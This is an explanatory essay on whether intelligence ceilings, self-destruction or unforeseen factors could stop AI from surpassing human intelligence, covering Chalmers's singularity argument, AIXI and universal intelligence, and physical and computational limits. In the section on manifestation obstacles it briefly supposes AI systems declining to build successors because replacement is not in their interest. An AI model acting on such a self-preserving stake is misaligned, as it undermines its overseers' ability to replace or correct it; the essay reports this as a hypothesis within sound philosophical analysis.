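# Whether intelligence ceilings, self-destruction or unforeseen factors could stop AI from surpassing human intelligence

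## What surpassing human intelligence means and what could prevent it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that such machines will in time do these things better than any person can. Most of their arguments include the condition that nothing prevents it. Three things that might prevent it are a ceiling on intelligence, self-destruction and unforeseen factors. A ceiling is a level of intelligence that machines of a given kind cannot exceed, however long people work on improving them. Self-destruction would mean that AI, as it grows more capable, destroys itself or the conditions for its own development. Unforeseen factors are those nobody has thought of yet, and they are hard to dismiss because forecasts about technology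 have often failed.

### Four thresholds

Machines have long beaten people at particular tasks. A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division, AlphaGo at the board game Go, and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins. But each does so in only one field, and nobody thinks AlphaGo's win meant that machines had surpassed human intelligence as a whole.

A broader threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches typical human performance on a very broad range of cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at median human performance on most such tasks. They expect the first AGI to be well above that level on many tasks, since current models already are. In their view, current models lack generality.

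To surpass human intelligence, an AI must outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, not just match a typical person. For example, it must be better at mathematics than the best mathematicians and better at negotiation than the best negotiators. An AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field is a superintelligence.

A still higher standard is to outperform organisations, where people do most of their hard thinking. A machine could be a better physicist than any living physicist and still get less done than the thousands who run a particle accelerator. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that meet this standard. As a rough test, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth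 of the time. The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could win any such contest by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

The thresholds should be distinguished because an obstacle may prevent AI from reaching one but not another. Brain emulation, for example, means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce how its owner behaves. A good emulation of an ordinary person would be an AGI, more or less by definition. But beyond a certain point, making the emulation more faithful would not make it more intelligent. If emulation were the only way to build AI, and nobody could improve an emulated brain, machines would reach the typical human level and then stop.

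### The argument that machines will go further

The best-known reason to expect more than that comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion", and he described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors.

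The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

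1. There will be AI, before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step, and the conclusion that there will be AI++, holds only "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which was cautious by the standards of earlier forecasters.

For the first step, Chalmers relies mostly on the argument that the brain is a machine, that people will learn to emulate it, and that the result will be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened this second argument by pointing out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and anyone considering the question would still live on one where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26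 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should be secondary.

The second step depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that they can easily improve, such as machine learning, a better learning algorithm or a longer training run should produce a more intelligent system. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that this step requires only a small, finite extension. That seems right, though "small" may understate the distance from an average person to the best person in every field at once.

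With the third step, the argument becomes Good's. It needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A teacher in a Berkeley audience showed how much the argument depends on this thesis by offering a parallel one. If people trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better ones, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and the result would be a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis fails for teaching because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and because the brain's capacity sets a limit. A defender of Good has to hold that designing AI differs from teaching in both respects.

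Whether AI will surpass people does not depend on the third step, though, because AI+ would already have surpassed them. Someone could reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect ordinary engineering to produce machines that overtake the best humans.

### Pigliucci's complaint

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version of the argument at a talk in New York. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that when people asked what "intelligence" meant, he fell back on an unspecified quantity called G. Worse, a defeater seemed to be anything that might get in the way. In that case, the claim that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters is trivially true.

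The complaint about defeaters is fair against the talk as Pigliucci describes it, but not against the published paper. In the paper, Chalmers uses the word only for things that stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war that destroyed the laboratories would be a defeater, but a law of nature that prevented any machine from being more intelligent than a person would not. Such a law would make the second premise false despite the proviso about defeaters.

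The paper shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be a capacity that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a given system can build into another. G is self-amplifying if people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and if any increase in G beyond that point raises G′ by at least the same proportion. Let δ be the ratio of the first such machine's G to that of its human makers. Each later generation can then multiply G by at least δ. If δ is 1.1, a 10 percent improvement per generation, G increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. Now let H be a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The argument requires only that a high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H. If that holds, H will explode along with G, absent defeaters.

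This answers the charge of vagueness, and it moves the burden somewhere more useful. Whether any real pair of capacities behaves like G and H is a question about the world, and a definition cannot settle it. (Formal measures of intelligence as such do exist, but the argument can proceed without them.)

### Where the argument can fail

In Chalmers's argument, an intelligence explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, a correlation between that capacity and others of interest, and systems that use the capacities they have. He calls the obstacles to these three conditions structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively.

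Structural obstacles could stop AI from surpassing human intelligence in three ways. People may already be at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence. There may be plenty of room above that level, but human intelligence may fall just short of what it takes to build anything more intelligent, so the process never takes off. Or the search may get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change brings an improvement even though much better designs exist. Chalmers doubts all three. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit. The arguments for the first two steps suggest that people are at the point of takeoff. And designers are not limited to small changes, since they can sometimes spot a promising design very different from their current one and move directly to it.

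Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose that a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would approach a limit of about 21 percent. If the gains shrank more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one, the total would grow without limit. Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling therefore depends on how fast they diminish. Even the first series, if it began at the level of the best humans, would leave machines about a fifth above them, which surpasses humans but falls short of superintelligence. Chalmers himself guesses that the gains would grow rather than shrink. He suggests that Alan Turing was not much more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example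 is suggestive, but it compares two humans, so it is weak evidence of how returns behave far above the human level.

A correlation obstacle would leave G growing while other abilities did not improve. Machines might become ever better at programming without getting any better at scientific problems or at making peace. According to The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Ned Block raised a related possibility in discussion with Chalmers, that human intelligence is a disparate "bag of tricks", which would not explode. The threshold for surpassing people requires nearly all cognitive tasks, so a machine that was superb at only half of them would not meet it. Chalmers answers that a machine lacking some ability may still know how to build another machine that has it.

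Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters in the strict sense. Some are situational, such as a global war, an accident with some other technology, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may lose the wish to build AI+, or governments may forbid it and enforce the ban. The machines may also decline to create successors, perhaps because they see that being replaced is not in their interest. Chalmers thought motivational obstacles were the most likely to stop the process. His commentators disagreed with one another. According to *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), a guide to the first half of the symposium, the writer Pamela McCorduck bets on structural obstacles, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan explores motivational ones.

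A ceiling is a structural obstacle, and a low enough one would make a premise of the argument false. Self-destruction is partly a situational disaster, since Chalmers allows that artificial systems might cause the catastrophe that ends their own development. But an AI could also damage its own workings without harming anything else, which looks more like a structural or motivational failure. The phrase "absent defeaters" leaves room for unforeseen factors. Chalmers gives examples of defeaters and sorts them into two categories, but he does not give a complete list or claim that considerations internal to AI can rule them out. An unforeseen factor could also be a flaw in one of the premises that no critic has yet noticed, rather than a defeater.

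### Preventing and delaying

Many of these obstacles would delay AI without stopping it. Genewein and colleagues distinguish fundamental limitations, which could halt progress for years or more, from frictions, which only slow it down. They say nobody yet knows which kind most of the bottlenecks on their list are. One bottleneck is the supply of human-written text for training models, which is growing more slowly than the amount models need. The shortage is a friction if AI systems can generate good training data themselves or gather it by acting in simulations. Otherwise, it might cause a plateau, an observed halt in improvement. Even a twenty-year plateau would be only a delay if someone then found a way around it.

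An obstacle has to be permanent to prevent AI from surpassing people rather than postpone it. A war that set technical progress back five hundred years would falsify Chalmers's claim that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, but not the claim that it will arrive eventually. Few of the candidate obstacles are permanent by nature. A ceiling fixed by physical law would be, and so would human extinction, at least if no machines were left to carry on. A ban would have to hold indefinitely in every country, against everyone with a reason to break it, and Chalmers doubts that this is feasible. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not even try, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

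Something that nothing permanently rules out may still never happen. No law of physics kept people from landing on the Moon again after 1972, and they had already shown they could do it, but nobody did for the next fifty years because the motive and the money had gone. A prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence therefore assumes more than that it is possible. It also assumes that someone will acquire the capacity to build such an AI, will want to use that capacity, and will remain able to use it for as long as the work takes. The emulation argument and the appeal to evolution bear mainly on possibility and capacity. They provide very little evidence about whether anyone will want to finish the work or remain able to.

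## Whether intelligence can have a maximum

A ceiling fixed by the nature of intelligence would be permanent, unlike a war or a ban. The idea assumes that intelligence comes in degrees and that there is a maximum. IQ, the most familiar scale, cannot show whether there is one, because a score only compares a person with other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 160 means that about one person in 30,000 would do as well. It does not show how much better anyone or anything could do. Finding out whether intelligence has a maximum requires a measure that does not depend on who else took the test.

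### A measure with a top

Legg and Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). (Both later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.) They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The reward stands in for the goal, as food does in animal training, because not every kind of machine can be given a task in words. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

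The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives its next action after any possible history. The sum Σ runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

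There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and consider that the intelligent answer, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

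A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In this version, programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits can simulate the environments, though real ones need far longer programs. A button game gives full reward to any agent that keeps pressing the left button. The Two Coins Game, with fair coins, gives an agent that always guesses one head half the full reward on average. A sequence game rewards continuing number patterns correctly. The agent can tell from its first observation which game it is in.

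| Environment | K | Weight | Button-presser | Learner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two Coins Game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sequence game | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Υ | | | 0.5625 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The button-presser always presses left, which counts as a guess of no heads in the coin game and as a wrong answer in the sequence game. The learner loses a little in the button game while it works out the rules, but its gains in the other games give it a higher overall score. No agent could score above 0.75, because fair coin flips are unpredictable.

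The full measure has a maximum too. The weights add up to no more than 1, and no environment gives a reward of more than 1, so no score can exceed 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent can reach 1 either, because the environments include one that never gives any reward, whatever the agent does, and every agent loses some of the possible score there.

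The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years before the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and initially gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule. It then finds the course of action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses, takes the next step and repeats the process. AIXI therefore maximises the same weighted average that the measure uses as its score, so no agent can score higher.

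AIXI is best on average, but other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player is answering "Yes". The questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes" at that point, so a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. More practically, an agent that starts with a lot of knowledge about Earth would do better here than AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI.

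No computer can run AIXI. Weighting its hypotheses requires the length of the shortest program for each environment. Finding that length would require trying all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. A computer can keep improving its estimates, but it can never finish the calculation. The universal intelligence measure has the same problem, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses an approximation to make a practical test possible.

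Machines can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this by imagining a program that stores AIXI's first k actions for every possible history in a table and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If later rewards count for less and less, a large enough k makes the difference negligible. Nobody has a procedure for filling in the table, so the proof shows that such programs exist but not how to build one. So there is a level no machine can exceed, but there is no best machine, because for any machine there is another that scores slightly higher. Genewein and colleagues note that for brute-force approximations to AIXI, even linear gains require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

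### Who is near the top

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this mattered little because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. For reasonable machines, that number is small.

Eight years later, Hutter himself, working with Leike, showed that the choice of reference machine can matter enormously. They constructed a machine on which a very short program describes a world that punishes the agent forever if it departs from a given pattern of behaviour. A version of AIXI that uses this machine follows the pattern, however foolish, unless it already expects almost no reward. It can then score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. Conversely, for any computer program, even one that does nothing, there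 is a reference machine that puts its score very close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They also call these machines unnatural, and a defender of the measure could rule them out, but nobody has found a criterion for a natural machine. One attempt was to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and success in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that software has no level of intelligence apart from the hardware that runs it. He derives an upper bound that holds only for a given physical embodiment, which he regards as a bottleneck.

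Each of these approaches still has a maximum, but who comes close to it depends on the choice of machine or weighting. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, an ordinary person can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on the reference machine, so neither ranking is worth much.

### Perfect play and the choice of scale

Games avoid this difficulty, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), a response to Chalmers's paper, uses two games as miniature worlds. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, nobody could behave more intelligently than a player who never loses. Simple programs easily learn to play this well by playing against themselves. Faster computers would not produce an intelligence explosion in that world, because there would be nothing left to improve. Players at the maximum can differ only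 in speed or in how much information they have.

Chess also has a perfect strategy. To find it, a player would follow every possible line to the end of the game, assume the opponent always chooses the best reply, and work backwards to the best move. But there are too many lines for any actual computer to follow. Hutter suspects that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess computer but probably not for a perfect Go computer, and it is easy to invent games that no computer could play perfectly. In such a world, there is a maximum that players can approach but never reach. Hutter thinks the real world resembles chess more than noughts and crosses in this respect, though it is vastly richer than either.

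Hutter points out that whether a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a player's intelligence is I on a scale where perfect play is 1, it can be converted to a new score of 1/(1−I). Players at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score grows without limit as I approaches 1. The new scale ranks the players in the same order but has no maximum.

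Hutter himself finds the original scale more plausible, since a player at 0.999 seems only slightly better than one at 0.998. But he allows that a tiny advantage might decide everything among nearly perfect agents, as a fraction of a second decides a race. Engineers already use both scales. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares a system's reliability with its mean time between failures. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails about once in 1,000. If its reliability reached 100 percent, the time between failures would become infinite, without any paradox. Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured and disappears when it is measured differently.

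The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and Go. The ratings are based on a model in which every player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A gap of d points therefore means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. With a 200-point gap, the stronger player's odds are about 3.2 to 1, which is a 76 percent chance of winning, ignoring draws. With an 800-point gap, they are 100 to 1.

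If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Ord complains that papers cite chess as a field where AI improves only linearly, when they could equally say that it improves exponentially. He sees the same problem in overall measures of AI progress, which could show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another.

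Taking logarithms changes the shape of a curve but not whether it has an upper limit, so if strength could grow forever, Elo could too. Hutter's rescaling changes both. Neither changes the order of the players, and whether there is a ceiling, meaning a level that no system can exceed, depends only on that order. A perfect player at noughts and crosses remains unbeatable even if its score is set to infinity. A flattening graph is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. On any test that reports the percentage of correct answers, scores must flatten as they near 100 percent, even if the systems taking it could go on to answer much harder questions.

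### Lower ceilings

AIXI is at the top of its scale, but real machines could stop far below it. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that AI might reach while improving itself. An intelligence explosion might end long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, and different explosions might end at different levels. Ord notes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that only those limits would stop an explosion.

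The limits of intelligence itself apply to every possible reasoner, so no new method could remove them. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, would face systems too chaotic to predict, and would lose some games because the rules favoured the other side.

Next come the limits on how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. Ord has in mind a civilisation that already has the best possible algorithms and hardware, so a better method is no help here either. It could only collect more resources, and that would be slow. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy. (How far physics would let computation go is a subject of its own.)

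The other four are different. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, but someone could replace silicon with another kind of computer. Similarly, the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same hardware, and a new kind of algorithm would remove that limit. Ord suggests that a new algorithm might be needed because much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. Where there is no clean way to rate an answer, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

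Training data could impose a ceiling because a lot of human knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on a particular context, so it never appears in the text that models learn from. A very intelligent system might then remain poor at certain skills. Gathering the missing data or finding a way to learn from less data would lift this ceiling. The process might also stall early because of some limitation in the AI that began it, but people could then start again from a different design.

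That makes two kinds of ceiling that no method can lift and four that a new method might. Those four could still last a very long time, since someone would have to find the method and may not. But each limits a kind of system rather than AI as a whole.

### Whether there is a single scale

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody has a measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can, but they do poorly at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly thinks that each kind of thinking has its own limit, and that improving one means giving up something in another. He compares minds with machines, which as a class can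 outrun, outlift and outcut people, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

If Kelly is right that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, it has no single maximum either. Each kind of thinking would have its own limit, and an AI might be close to some limits and far from others. His argument therefore does little to support the idea that one barrier could keep AI from surpassing human intelligence. It counts against superintelligence in another way, because it suggests that no single mind could be good at everything.

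The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to give that suggestion a mathematical basis. On his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, he cites David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, which show that an algorithm that does better than average on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest. For example, a player sees two of three cards, each marked 0 or 1, and guesses the third. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of them. A rule that expects the pattern to continue is right for 000 and 111 but wrong for 001 and 110.

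The result depends on the arrangements being equally likely. Suppose 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as any other arrangement. When the first two cards match, one player guesses that the third will match them and another guesses that it won't. Both guess 0 when the first two differ. The first player is then right 8 times in 12, and the second 4 times in 12. The real world is far more regular than a world chosen at random from all possible ones would be, so some ways of thinking work better in it than others. Legg and Hutter's measure also weights environments unequally, which is why agents can score differently on it.

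Hoel accepts this limitation of the theorems, so he relies on a broader "principle" drawn from evolution. No organism could be fitter than every other in every habitat, since it would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. By analogy, no one brain or network could play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers, bluff at poker and tell a funny story. He first published the essay in 2017, when it was hard to get a network trained on one task to do well at another. He has since added that single systems now do well at many tasks and that he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

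Even if the principle is true, it would not stop AI from surpassing human intelligence. One commenter on the essay observed that the theorems do not stop people from being better than lizards at a huge range of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only for a mind that already makes the best possible use of its resources, and people may be far from that. The principle also compares a general system with the best specialist at each task, while surpassing human intelligence means beating the best human at each. A general AI could lose every game to a dedicated chess program and still beat every grandmaster. It could also use the chess program, as a person uses a calculator.

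Comparing AI with humans doesn't require a single scale of intelligence either. If an AI does better than the best human at mathematics, medicine, negotiation and every other task on a list, it has a higher average whatever weight each task has, so people who disagree about what intelligence is would still agree on the ranking. If the AI loses at only a few tasks, someone could reverse the ranking by giving those tasks enough weight. The smaller the AI's wins and the larger its losses, the less weight that takes.

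The list has to leave some tasks out. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, even a squirrel, one can describe an environment that gives full reward for what that agent does and none for anything else. Kelly is therefore right that nothing could be more intelligent than people in every conceivable respect, but predictions of superintelligence don't require that. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present or future human interest, although AIXI would lose many of its guarantees if the restriction were strict.

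Some measures of intelligence therefore have a maximum, including the most general one that anyone has defined, but the existence of a maximum does not show how close people are to it. Perfect play is the maximum in both noughts and crosses and chess. An attentive adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever do better. In chess, machines overtook the best humans long ago and still fall short of perfect play.

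## Limits set by physics, computation and unpredictability

Physics and mathematics also set limits that no mind can exceed, but these too can keep AI from surpassing people only if people are already close to them. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye reviews the main limits and argues that more intelligence cannot remove any of them. He also thinks it is increasingly clear that the human brain "converges on physical limits", but he gives no figures. The brain's energy use allows a rough check of this claim.

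### Energy and speed

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing information takes energy. A computer erases a bit by setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. But two different states of a closed system can never become the same state, so the old value must leave a trace somewhere. If the trace is in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise the trace is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit produces at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

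At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Nobody knows how many it makes, or even how best to count the brain's operations. Researchers have instead estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 10^14 instructions a second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations a second, and judged that 10^15 would more likely than not be enough. (A floating-point operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.)

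If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, each one takes 2 × 10^-14 joules, about 7 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The real gap is probably smaller, because a single operation can require many erasures. An ordinary chip multiplies two numbers by passing bits through thousands of logic gates, many of which discard information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input can't be recovered from a 0. If each operation requires a few thousand erasures, the brain uses a few thousand times the minimum energy, or only a few tens of times at the top of Carlsmith's range. The brain may therefore be quite efficient, at least compared with a computer that works by erasing bits.

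Computers can compute without erasing information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output always determines the input, and Landauer showed that reversible steps like this need not produce any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps. So in principle, a machine could perform far more operations than the number of erasures Landauer's bound allows.

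Even if no machine could do more thinking per joule than the brain, machines could use more joules. The brain is limited to the power a human body can supply. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains. Machines can therefore far exceed the brain's power supply, though this doesn't make a data centre 50 million times as intelligent, since chips may waste most of the energy.

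Lloyd's own bound is on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a state that can be reliably distinguished from the first, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore do at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs more slowly. Lloyd sets E to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², and gets a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962, about a quarter as high, though Lloyd reports that critics found several faults in Bremermann's derivation, including a misreading of the uncertainty principle.

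| | Number per second | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer to match a brain (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | Floating-point operations |
| 20 watts at body temperature (Landauer) | 7 × 10^21 | Bit erasures |
| 1 gigawatt at body temperature (Landauer) | 3 × 10^29 | Bit erasures |
| 1 kilogram (Bremermann) | 1.4 × 10^50 | Bits processed |
| 1 kilogram (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 | Elementary logical operations |

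Lloyd's bound is more than 30 orders of magnitude above the brain, but a machine is unlikely to get near it. Almost all of an ordinary laptop's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and it uses billions of electrons to store each bit reliably. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a paper on where in the universe computation and life could occur, adds that noise limits how long a computation can run before it decays. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limits. Physics therefore allows far more computation than the brain performs, but these limits don't establish how much of it engineers can achieve.

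The speed of light is also a distant limit. The fastest nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. Raye is right that signals take longer to cross a bigger computer, but a computer could be hundreds of kilometres wide before they took as long as nerve signals take to cross a brain. Engineering presents a more immediate difficulty. Genewein and colleagues point out that, as models grow, computers can take longer to move data between chips and memory than to calculate with it.

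### What no program can decide

Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case, however fast it runs. The best-known is whether a given program will eventually stop, and its undecidability also keeps any computer from running AIXI. Suppose a program H could answer this question correctly for every program. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

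Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Raye concludes that a superintelligence could find out what another one will do only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a single method that works for all programs. People often work out what a particular program will do by reading it. Engineers also prove that some safety-critical programs behave correctly, and they design those programs to make the proof possible.

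Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the same problem. Imagine a set of axioms and rules for arithmetic that proves only true statements and can settle every statement one way or the other. To find out whether a program stops, a computer could list all the possible proofs, shortest first, until it came to one that settled the matter. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So any such system must leave some statements unsettled. Mathematicians can add an unsettled statement as a new axiom, but the new system has unsettled statements of its own. (Some philosophers have argued that people escape this limit and machines don't, which is an argument for a ceiling near the human level.)

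Gödel's theorem does limit one design for a self-improving AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, so it would miss any improvement that it couldn't prove. AI developers instead try a change, test it and keep it if the results are better, and the theorem doesn't prevent that.

### Hard problems and good answers

Many questions are decidable but take too long to answer. Roughly, a problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in P if it can also quickly find one. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though there is no generally accepted proof. If they are right,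 no mind could have a quick method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem exactly.

An almost exact answer may be much easier to find. The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one would save less than 0.01 percent. In May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years of computing on one computer, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. A superintelligence might have found the route or the proof sooner, but it could not have found a shorter route.

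Good approximations aren't always available. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to set true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Setting the variables by coin flips satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three flips go the wrong way. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no quick method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths, even when it is possible to satisfy all the conditions. His result applies only to the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. Genewein and colleagues say that to rule out a practical ability for superintelligence, someone would have to show that the problem allows no good approximation, and that theory has much less to offer on that question. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding one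 and running it.

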